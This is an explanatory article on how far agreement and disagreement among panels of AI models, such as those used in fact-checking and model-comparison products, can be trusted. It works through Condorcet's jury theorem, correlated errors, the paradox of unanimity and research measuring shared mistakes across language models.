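# What Agreement and Disagreement Between AI Systems Say About Uncertainty

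## What can agreement and disagreement between AI systems tell us?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. They write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so people often check an answer by putting the same question to other systems separately and comparing the answers. People and institutions tend to take agreement as reassurance and disagreement as a warning. The systems that answer form a panel, which can also consist of several copies of one model. The vote pattern is how the panel's answers split, such as 5-0, 4-1 or 3-2.

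*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes people turning to a second and third model when they cannot verify an answer themselves. The difficulty is that people who need such a panel see only its verdicts.

### Who compares answers

Several products now compare answers from different AI models for the user. Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, has a mode called Model Council that runs one question through GPT and Claude models at the same time. It keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes alone. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the feature on March 30, 2026, according to The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces two new multi-model capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher*. The AI search company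 Perplexity had launched its own Model Council that February, according to Thomson Reuters. Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* applies the same idea to code. Models from several companies review a program, and the developer sees which criticisms they share.

The consumer app OneAnswerAI queries models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It accepts only information that their consensus supports, according to Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* (November 2026). Microsoft shows readers the disagreement and leaves them to deal with it, whereas a strict consensus filter would drop a correct point that only one model made.

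AI developers also use panels as judges. They need to know which of two replies is better, or what mark an essay deserves, and human marking is slow, so they ask AI models and often pool several verdicts. A third use is fact-checking. In February 2026 the British charity Full Fact began putting a neutrally worded question about each claim it was checking to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, just before it published its own findings. In a larger exercise, *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking platform Lenz had five systems judge 1,000 claims submitted by users.

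### Four cases

AI systems on a panel can agree on a right or wrong answer, and they can disagree whether or not the evidence settles the question.

AI systems can agree and be right. In 2026, an AI-generated picture circulated that supposedly showed the cabin window of a Ryanair flight on which a passenger had nearly been sucked out. When Full Fact asked about it again after publishing its article on the fake, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered correctly.

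AI systems form a false consensus when they agree on an answer that is wrong or that the available evidence does not support. The car wash question is a well-known example. A user of the social network Mastodon asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash the car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-meter version twenty times with no other instructions, and it was wrong every time. The model corrected itself in 95% of those runs when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, so missing knowledge does not explain the error very well. Models also fail on other questions of this kind. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 tasks with a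 similar hidden obstacle, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. They had selected the tasks to provoke failures, so this figure does not show how often models fail in everyday use.

AI systems may disagree because the evidence is inconclusive. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of a medical scan in which one diagnostic system reports nothing concerning while another raises the possibility of cancer. If the scan fits both readings, the disagreement fairly reflects what anyone can know from it, and a further test is needed to settle the question.

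AI systems can also disagree when the evidence is settled, and from the outside this looks like a real disagreement. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* recounts that in late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 insisted that a seahorse emoji exists, and produced a unicorn and then a wave when it tried to show it, while Google's AI Mode correctly answered that there is none. Anyone can check this in Unicode, the standard that defines emoji. This is a false disagreement, and so is one where the systems give the same answer in different words.

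A user cannot tell from the votes alone which case applies. Before Full Fact published its article on the Ryanair picture, the same three models had all called the picture real. A user who asked them before and after would have seen a 3-0 vote both times, first for the wrong answer and then for the right one. Both companies that replied to Full Fact disputed the set-up. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel. OpenAI objected that this channel differs from the consumer product and that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the images themselves. The example therefore concerns particular versions, but a 3-0 vote is ambiguous whichever versions are used. Split votes are no easier to interpret. Sasahara and colleagues show that even a panel of competent and fully independent advisers will often be divided while its majority is right, because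 each adviser errs now and then.

### What a split can come from

A panel of AI systems can disagree for five reasons: chance variation in a single model's answers, differences in what the models know, an ambiguous question, a fact that nobody knows yet, and a dispute about values. More than one of these can occur at once.

A language model normally picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so it can answer the same question differently the next time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), researchers had AI judges repeat comparisons between pairs of models ten times each. One comparison tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 beats the older Opus 4.1 on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding prompts. One judge, Claude Haiku, supported that ranking in five runs and contradicted it in the other five. The least steady judge reversed individual verdicts about 40 times as often as the steadiest.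 A 3-2 vote among unsteady judges may well flip if the vote is repeated.

Irrelevant layout features can have a similar effect. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, did well on multiple-choice questions when the correct option was "A" and worse than random guessing when it was anywhere else, according to *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026). Reshuffling the options changes such a model's answers without changing its knowledge.

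Differences in knowledge are easiest to see where one system can search the web and another cannot. In an earlier round of Lenz's test, in May 2026, systems assessed the claim that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, had been nominated for the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro judged it false, Gemini 3 Pro with search and Perplexity's Sonar Pro judged it true, and a later check confirmed the nomination, as Digital Today reported. The obvious difference between Gemini 3 Pro's two verdicts was access to search.

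Published sources may also conflict with one another. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) sorts such conflicts on obscure facts into four types: changes over time, differences of scope or definition, differences in measurement, and directly contradictory reports. The 32 models it tested completely recalled the competing accounts in 38.9% of the measurement conflicts on average, but in only 18.3% of those involving changes over time. If two models have each retained a different account, they will contradict each other even though published sources support both answers.

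When a question is ambiguous, AI systems can give different answers without any of them being wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) includes the question of which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in the *Asterix* comics. In July 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 showed two pictures of a bird-shaped bow and wrote below them that the animal is typically a sea monster or dragon-like creature. According to the series' official site, the artist, Albert Uderzo, changed the figurehead from album to album, so systems that named different animals could each be right about some album.

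Something similar happens in technical work. *Doc2CI* (2026) asked many models to write the configuration files that control automated software testing, then examined why the files differed. Told to use the operating system Ubuntu 22.04, one model wrote "dist: jammy" and another wrote "os: ubuntu-22.04", and both are correct. Of the 86 disagreements classified, 68 resulted from how the benchmark scored the files or how complete the files were. In the other 18, a model's output was broken. The researchers conclude that several defensible readings are a reason to consult several models, a real gap in ability is a reason to choose a better model, and a scoring artefact is a reason to fix the scoring.

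Models with identical information can reasonably disagree when that information does not settle the question. The answer may not exist yet, as with next year's inflation rate, or the available evidence may be inconclusive, as when a scan leaves it unclear whether a patient has a tumor. Better retrieval of what people already know will not resolve these disagreements, but time or a new measurement may.

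Disagreements about values are different again, because no future measurement will settle them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), researchers gave 12 models scenarios in which two values conflict, and scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each reply favored each value. The models disagreed strongly in 43,960 scenarios. Some of this disagreement may reflect unclear instructions more than different values. OpenAI's models all follow one written specification but disagreed strongly among themselves in 26,295 scenarios, and the researchers take such cases as a sign that the specification is ambiguous. Sasahara and colleagues contrast the question of whether two drugs interact, which has a correct answer, with the question of whether a policy is fair, which usually does not. A system that reconciles the votes on a contested question can hide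 a legitimate disagreement.

A user can separate some of these sources by experiment. Asking the same model again shows how much its answers vary by chance, giving every model the same documents removes much of the difference in knowledge, and stating the question more precisely reduces ambiguity. If the models still disagree, the cause is more likely to be inconclusive evidence or differing values, though some models could also be making an error that these steps don't correct.

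### Within-model and between-model uncertainty

Within-model uncertainty is how much one model's answers vary when somebody asks it again. A simple gauge is self-consistency, the share of its repeated answers that match its most common one. Between-model uncertainty is how much answers vary from model to model beyond the variation within each. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn the two into numbers (under the names aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty). They take a score *s* for how similar two answers are in meaning, and average it over pairs of answers:

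$$U_{\text{within}} = 1 - \bar{s}(\text{own}, \text{own})$$

$$U_{\text{between}} = \bar{s}(\text{own}, \text{own}) - \bar{s}(\text{own}, \text{others})$$

Suppose that *s* is 1 for identical verdicts and 0 for opposite ones. If one model always answers "true" and four others always answer "false", the first model's within-model uncertainty is 0 and its between-model uncertainty is 1. If all five models instead answer "true" or "false" at random with equal probability, any two answers match half the time, whether they come from one model or two, so within-model uncertainty is 0.5 and between-model uncertainty is 0. A user who asks each model once sees a 4-1 vote every time in the first situation and nearly a third of the time in the second, and can only tell the two situations apart by repeating the question.

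*Pinned and Still Unstable* reports a case in which AI judges were each steady across runs but contradicted each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supported ranking Gemini 2.5 Flash above the lighter Flash-Lite in nine of ten runs, while Haiku supported it in none. A preference for longer or shorter replies may explain part of the disagreement, since one of two statistical corrections for length reversed Haiku's preference.

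Both measures can miss an error that a model repeats and other models share. On the car wash question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated one wrong answer, and the other systems in the original test gave it too, so both kinds of uncertainty would have been low. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that between-model uncertainty can stay low even when the model being tested is wrong, if the comparison models are nearly identical to it.

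### Ground truth and calibration

Checking whether a panel was right requires ground truth, an accepted correct answer to score the verdicts against. For emoji, this is a public list. For political fact-checking, it is usually the judgment of professionals. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* scored 15 models against the six-step ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, had given to more than 6,000 claims. Sometimes the ground truth comes from another AI model. Hamidieh and colleagues had a version of Llama 3 decide which answers counted as correct, which is practical but adds another possible source of error.

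Human ground truth can also be unreliable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports the marks for one answer in a Thai bar exam. Three AI judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6, while three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 did so because the candidate had left out the decisive legal provision. The AI judges' close agreement would suggest that the right mark was clear, even though the qualified examiners disagreed widely.

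A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives a hundred verdicts with 90% confidence, about ninety should be correct. Lenz asked its five systems for a confidence score from 1 to 10 with every verdict, and 76% of the scores were 9 or 10. The average scores ranged from 8.2 for Claude Fable 5 to 9.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with search, on essentially the same claims, so a 9 from one system may not mean the same as a 9 from another. Lenz could not determine whether any of the systems was well calibrated, because nobody had established the correct verdicts.

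Reading a 4-1 vote as 80% certainty is calibrated only if majorities of four out of five are right about 80% of the time, and counting votes doesn't guarantee that they are.

### A panel of five

Suppose a nurse asks five AI systems whether the claim "these two drugs interact dangerously when taken together" is true. Each system gets the same wording, answers alone, and returns a verdict of true or false, a confidence score and a few sentences of reasoning. The verdicts can split 5-0, 4-1 or 3-2.

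This set-up simplifies the one that Lenz used in July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro with search, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5. All five systems could search the web, and Lenz tried to block its own site so that they would not find its published verdicts. The systems chose from five verdicts, ranging from "True" through "Mixed" to "False", and all gave the same one on 37% of the 997 usable claims. Using only two verdicts makes the arithmetic easier but loses the degree of disagreement, since "True" is much closer to "Mostly True" than to "False". Lenz also deliberately left out a "don't know" option, so a system could express doubt only through its confidence score. Lenz used the majority verdict as a reference point for measuring dissent and did not assume it was true.

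If all five systems tell the nurse the claim is true, they may have found the interaction in the official product information, or they may all have relied on the same mistaken web page. If they split 3-2, the clinical evidence may be thin, two systems may have missed a recent safety notice, or the five may differ over what counts as dangerous. The vote count doesn't show which explanation is right, so the nurse has to look at the systems' reasons and sources.

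## Why would agreement be evidence, and how much do shared errors weaken it?

Agreement between AI systems is evidence for an answer if they are more likely to agree on it when it is right than when it is wrong. Its strength depends on how accurate the systems are and how often they make the same mistakes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out the most favorable case, in which each adviser errs independently.

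### Five independent advisers

Suppose that each of the nurse's five systems is right 80% of the time, whether the claim about the two drugs is true or false, and that the nurse starts with even odds. Each system is then four times as likely to answer "true" if the claim is true (80%) as if it is false (20%). Every "true" multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by four, and every "false" divides them by four. If *p* is the accuracy of each system,

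$$\text{odds after the vote} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\text{votes for}\,-\,\text{votes against}}$$

A 5-0 vote for "true" gives odds of 4 to the fifth power, or 1024 to 1 (a probability of 99.9%). In a 4-1 vote, the dissenting vote cancels one of the four supporting votes, which leaves a margin of three and odds of 64 to 1 (98.5%). A 3-2 vote gives odds of 4 to 1 (80%), the same as one system's answer alone.

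The starting odds also matter. If only one in a hundred of the drug pairs that nurses ask about interacts dangerously, a 5-0 vote for "true" gives odds of about 10 to 1 that the claim is true, and after a 4-1 vote it is still more likely to be false than true.

Systems are independent if, on questions with the same correct answer, an error by one does not change the chance that another errs. Independent systems can still agree often if they are accurate, because they will often both be right.

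Sasahara and colleagues give the modern form of Condorcet's theorem: if independent advisers are each right more often than chance, the majority's accuracy over many questions approaches 100% as the panel grows. At 80% each, the majority of five is right 94% of the time and the majority of eleven almost 99%. If each adviser is right less often than chance, adding advisers makes the majority less accurate. At 40% each, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

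### When the systems repeat one source

Now suppose that on 30% of questions all five systems repeat one source, such as a widely copied web page, and that this source is also right 80% of the time. On the remaining questions they err independently, as before. Each system is still right on 80% of questions, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the shared source.

Out of 1,000 questions, the shared source produces 300 unanimous votes, 240 right and 60 wrong. The other 700 questions produce about 229 unanimous votes that are right and almost none that are wrong. The panel is unanimous on about 530 questions and right on about 469 of those, or 89%. The odds that a 5-0 vote is right are now about 8 to 1, down from 1,024 to 1.

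A 4-1 majority is still right about 98% of the time. That split can occur only on questions where the systems answered independently, because on the others they all repeat the source. In this example, a 4-1 majority is therefore more likely to be right than a 5-0 vote.

With the shared source, the proportion of the panel's wrong majorities that are unanimous rises from about 0.6% to about 60%. The majority's overall accuracy falls only from 94% to 90%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy might think the shared source fairly harmless.

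### The paradox of unanimity

Sasahara and colleagues call this effect the "paradox of unanimity". Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyzed it in *Too good to be true* for police line-ups, among other cases. They used figures from earlier experiments, in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect stands out, and that in a biased line-up each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous identifications and then falls, never reaching 95%. If one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the peak comes after five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

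Honest witnesses with imperfect memories should sometimes disagree. A long run of identical answers is therefore unlikely in a fair line-up and quite likely in a biased one, so each further identification also raises the probability of bias. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict. They caution that their curves for the court are only roughly right, partly because judges who talk to one another do not vote independently.

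A biased line-up carries no information about guilt, so with enough unanimous witnesses the probability of guilt falls back to the 50% it started from. In the panel example, the shared source is right 80% of the time, so the probability that a unanimous answer is right falls only to 80%. It is 90% with three systems, 89% with five, 84% with ten and just over 80% with twenty, which makes twenty unanimous systems hardly better evidence than one. Gunn and colleagues describe the same pattern in another example, a laboratory test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. Some potteries had contaminated their clay in a way that usually produces a positive result. If 80% of the contaminated pots are British, the probability of British origin settles at 80% as positive results accumulate.

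In another variation, the test still works on contaminated pots but is less accurate. Confidence first falls as contamination becomes likely, then climbs toward certainty because even weak independent evidence adds up. This corresponds to a panel whose members usually repeat the shared source but sometimes detect its mistakes.

Dissent does not in itself support the majority. The 4-1 vote looks safer than the 5-0 vote because the example assumes that all questions are equally difficult. Under that assumption, we learn only two things from a dissenting vote, which are one system's opinion and that the panel was not repeating the shared source. In practice, a split also suggests that the question is hard.

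Suppose half of the independently answered questions are easy, with each system right 99% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 61% of the time. Average accuracy is still 80%. But most 4-1 votes now come from hard questions, and a 5-0 vote is now more reliable than a 4-1 majority, right about 91% of the time compared with about 82%.

| Vote | Independent, equal difficulty | Shared source on 30% of questions | Shared source and unequal difficulty |
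|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 33% of votes, 99.9% right | 53% of votes, 89% right | 67% of votes, 91% right |
| 4-1 | 42% of votes, 98% right | 29% of votes, 98% right | 14% of votes, 82% right |
| 3-2 | 26% of votes, 80% right | 18% of votes, 80% right | 20% of votes, 61% right |

The example also assumes that the systems copy the source perfectly. If each one misreports it 5% of the time, some 4-1 votes also come from the shared source. The accuracy of 4-1 majorities then drops from 98% to about 95%, assuming all questions are equally difficult. The example therefore shows that unanimity can be much weaker evidence than independent voting would suggest, but not that a split is generally safer. How often real panels are unanimous and wrong is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

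### Measuring shared errors

Real systems rarely copy one source outright on some questions and ignore it on the rest. A more general measure is the error correlation *r*, which is 0 if two systems' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If the systems have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of questions that both get wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

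*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for false claims that two models both accept, and it holds for errors of any kind. The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. Two systems that each err on 10% of questions are both wrong on 1% if their errors are independent, and on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% if *r* is 0.4.

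A user who relies on agreement needs to know how often an agreed answer is wrong. On yes-or-no questions, two systems with independent errors and 10% error rates agree 82% of the time, and about 1.2% of their shared answers are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they agree 89% of the time, but about 5.2% of their shared answers are wrong. Getting the same answer from a second system still reduces the risk of error from 10% to about 5%, but with independent errors the risk would fall to about 1%.

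Gorbett and colleagues also calculate the share of the more accurate system's errors that the other system exposes by disagreeing. In the example with equal error rates, the second system exposes 90% of the first one's errors if the two systems' errors are independent and 54% if *r* is 0.4.

To reduce joint errors, a user can look for a second system that is more accurate or one that errs differently. Gorbett and colleagues point out that these aims can conflict. Suppose the user replaces the second system with a less similar one, so that *r* falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but the new system errs on 20% of questions. The two systems are then wrong together on 4.4% of questions, hardly better than the original 4.6%.

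For larger panels there is a convenient summary, the effective number of votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from survey statistics, where it corrects for respondents who resemble one another:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Here *k* is the number of systems and *r* is their average error correlation. The formula is based on how much the systems' average error rate varies from question to question. Averaging *k* independent systems divides the variance (a measure of that variation) by *k*. Correlated errors reduce this benefit, and the effective number is how many independent systems would have the same variance when averaged.

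| Error correlation *r* | 5 systems | 20 systems | Limit, however many systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit is 1/*r*, or 2.5 votes at a correlation of 0.4. At that correlation, going from five systems to twenty adds less than half a vote. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 on one task for nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which puts the limit at about 2.6.

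The effective number of votes describes a panel over many questions and can mislead when applied to a single vote. In the shared-source example, *r* is exactly 0.3, so five systems count as about 2.3 votes. With 2.3 votes, the odds formula gives a unanimous answer about a 96% chance of being right, but the true figure is 89%. The same correlation can come from many small overlaps or from a few occasions when every system fails at once, and those occasions matter most for unanimous votes.

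Shared errors can weaken unanimity as evidence without making the majority less accurate, as Sasahara and colleagues show with a constructed panel of three advisers. All three are right on 50% of the questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none are right on 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and the error correlation is about 0.52. The majority is right on 80% of questions, slightly more than the 78.4% expected from independent advisers. But the panel's unanimous answers are right only 71% of the time, compared with 93% under independence, while its 2-1 majorities are always right.

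Errors can also correlate without any common source, because some questions are harder for everyone. In the earlier mix of easy and hard questions, the systems answer each question independently, yet *r* is about 0.23 over the whole set. A user who cannot tell which questions are hard should treat this as real dependence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates the point with a class whose teacher explains some topics well and others badly, so students who never copy still get the same problems wrong. But a developer trying to repair a panel needs to separate the causes, because replacing a model may remove errors from a shared source but will not make a hard question easier.

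### Why good advisers often disagree

Sasahara and colleagues also calculate how often accurate, independent advisers disagree. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side, since a lone dissenter may just have made a mistake.

If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right (over 99.999%). Yet two or more advisers dissent in about 61% of cases, because on average two of the twenty are wrong on each question. A user who took every such split as a warning would often distrust the majority when it was right.

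As such a panel grows, both a correct majority and a visible split become nearly certain. Sasahara and colleagues show that if each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely, at a panel size of 6 for advisers who are right 60% of the time, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. If each adviser's accuracy is *p*, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a unanimous vote by about *p* and the chance of a wrong majority by about √(4*p*(1−*p*)). The boundary is at 80% because the two factors are equal there.

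The majority remains reliable at this crossing. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the panel splits 95% of the time, its majority is right 94% of the time, and both happen together in 89% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues propose the crossing as a reference point for experiments on how to present votes to users. It is not a limit on how many advisers to ask.

A narrow vote is still weaker evidence than a wide one. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority of those 14 advisers has a 93.8% chance of being right. If the vote is 8-6, the chance is 84.5%. Only the margin counts in the odds formula, so an 8-6 vote is as informative as two advisers agreeing with no dissent, and an 11-10 vote is as informative as one adviser's opinion. This holds only if the user knows how accurate the advisers are on the particular question. If twenty systems that are usually right 80% of the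 time split 11-9, the question is probably harder than usual for them, and the majority is less likely to be right than the formula implies.

How often a panel splits does not show which side is right. Advisers who are each right 30% of the time split exactly as often as advisers who are each right 70% of the time, because the only difference is which answer gets the larger share of votes.

This matters when someone asks one model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. Repeated answers under fixed settings are nearly independent, and Sasahara and colleagues note that their formula for splits then applies exactly. But every answer to that question has the same chance of being right. If that chance is below one half, asking more times makes the most common answer more likely to be wrong. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car wash question wrong all twenty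 times.

Gunn and colleagues found a similar limit in cryptography, where computers repeat a randomized test to check that a number is prime. Each round lets a non-prime number through at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to about 1 in 10³⁸. But all the rounds run on one machine, and a memory fault could make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of such a fault at about 3 in 10¹³ over a month on a computer without error-correcting memory. Repeating the test on that machine can't reduce the risk below this figure.

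Independent advisers should split at a predictable rate, so a panel that splits less often may have correlated errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit". They simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, whose answers partly depended on a hidden common factor. Independent advisers would split on 95% of questions, but the simulated panels split on about 82.5% with a weaker common factor and 63% with a stronger one. As splits became rarer, unanimous errors became far more frequent. Independent advisers would all be wrong on one question in twenty million, but the simulated advisers were all wrong on about one in 2,000 with the weaker factor and one in 66 with the stronger.

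A developer can count splits without knowing the correct answers, which makes the dissent deficit attractive as a diagnostic. But the expected number of splits depends on how accurate the advisers are, and estimating that normally takes questions with known answers. A deficit can also appear without any shared source. If half the questions are easy (89% accuracy) and half are close to a coin toss (51%), 14 advisers who are independent on every question split on 73% of them, instead of the 95% predicted from their average accuracy. One weak adviser who is often the lone dissenter can lower the rate too. And correlation does not always reduce splits. Sasahara and colleagues describe a four-adviser panel with positively correlated errors that splits 40% of the time, where independence predicts 26%. A dissent deficit is therefore a reason to investigate a panel, but its size doesn't measure how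 dependent the advisers are. Sasahara and colleagues leave testing it on real panels to future work.

### Does a follower's agreement count?

Philosophers have debated the same problem with human experts. Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* that a layperson choosing between rival experts shouldn't always side with the one who has more supporters. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if there are a thousand followers and each is as reliable as the guru, their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe him.

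Goldman proves this with the same likelihood ratios that underlie the odds formula. Let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts each asserting a claim *H*. Hearing both multiplies the odds of *H* by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction is what *X*'s opinion is worth alone, and the second is what *Y* adds. A blind follower always repeats *X*, whether *H* is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 divided by 1 and *Y* adds nothing. The fraction is also 1 if *Y* agrees with *X* 80% of the time, regardless of whether *X* is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". *Y*'s agreement adds something only if *Y* is more likely to agree with *X* when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong.

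Goldman describes two ways this can happen. *Y* may reach the conclusion without relying on *X*, as a second eyewitness or someone running a separate experiment would. Or *Y* may start from *X*'s reasons, look for objections that *X* had missed, and find that they fail. Goldman adds that experts in one field are often influenced by the same third party even if they never influence each other. Similarly, AI systems that learned from the same texts share an influence even when they answer separately.

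*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that the principle behind Goldman's examples is not true in general and that his formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey (2013) raises a different objection in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*. As Barnett recounts it, people who rely on someone else usually do so critically, considering whether the source is trustworthy and whether the answer fits with what else they know, so their agreement counts for something even though it depends on the source. People who merely parrot a source add nothing, but Lackey thinks their irrationality already explains this, so no special principle about dependence is needed.

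Barnett illustrates the dispute with a student, Chad, who copies exam answers from another student, Beth. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, so the odds that her answer is correct are 5 to 1. If Chad copies blindly, the odds stay at 5 to 1. If he checks her work and catches half of her mistakes, he agrees every time she is right and half the time she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds to 10 to 1. Agreement from an independent student as good as Beth would raise them to 25 to 1. Lackey is right that Chad's dependent opinion can count as evidence, but Goldman's ratio gives the same result. The careful copier is therefore a counterexample only to the cruder rule that dependent opinions never add anything.

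The case is harder if Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it because he knows she is good at logic and trusts her. Lackey counts his agreement as extra evidence. Barnett replies that the evidence is Chad's favorable opinion of Beth. If Chad had missed the exam, an outsider who knew his opinion of her would have just as much reason to trust her answer.

Barnett also argues that irrationality cannot be the whole explanation, because perfectly rational people can have fully dependent opinions without any copying. He imagines millions of people who determine the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. If they all judge a chicken to be male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had judged it. Barnett concludes that opinions are fully dependent if an informed observer could have been certain beforehand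 that they would match. Several AI systems that retrieve the same web page and read it correctly would be like these chicken-sexers.

Unpredictability does not make an opinion independent, however. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six. Otherwise he copies her. Nobody can be sure what he will write, and he is right more often than not. But he is just as likely to match her when she is wrong as when she is right, so his answer adds no evidence for anyone who has seen hers. Similarly, if an AI system is otherwise repeating what another one said, random variation in its wording or verdicts produces some disagreement but adds no evidence.

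Agreement can also be stronger evidence than it would be if errors were independent. Barnett describes two students who each answer five out of six questions correctly but, because their strengths are complementary, never both get the same question wrong. Their error correlation is −0.2, which gives a joint error rate of zero in the formula. They agree on only two thirds of the questions, but their shared answer is always right. Barnett concedes that such a perfect match is unrealistic but expects milder versions to occur. This is a reason to add a model to an AI panel if it is strong where the others are weak, as long as it does not make many more errors of its own.

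## How independent are today's AI systems of one another?

AI models from different companies share mistakes far more often than independent models would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for more than 350 models by taking multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counting how often they had picked the same wrong option. Counting all agreement would have been less informative, because two accurate models often agree because both are right.

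### How often models choose the same wrong answer

On HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's Palmyra X v3 picked the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

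A shared company explains little of this agreement. With other features held equal, two models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on HELM. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Both effects are small compared with the 30-point gap on Hugging Face between real pairs of models and random picks.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared each model's ratings with human ratings. For a typical pair of models, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, and it made no clear difference whether the two models came from the same company. This figure may be too high, because any quirk in a human rating affects every model's difference from it.

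Random picking also underestimates how often independent models would give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic, between 53% and 65% of the models' wrong answers fell on the most popular of three wrong options. If 65% of wrong answers go to one option and the rest split evenly, two models that choose wrong answers independently will match about 48% of the time. Tempting options could therefore account for much of the 60% agreement on HELM, and they weaken agreement as evidence just as a shared source does.

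Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, accounted for both question difficulty and tempting wrong options. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test. For each pair of models, they measured a question's difficulty by how many of the other 16 models failed it. They then estimated how often each model in the pair fails questions of that difficulty, and multiplied the two rates to estimate how often both would fail if they were independent. They also used the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was.

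Pairs of models both within and across families still failed together, and picked the same wrong option, more often than this predicts. These models included GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test may understate the dependence. If all 18 models had learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, the question would count as a hard one, and their shared failure would not show up as dependence.

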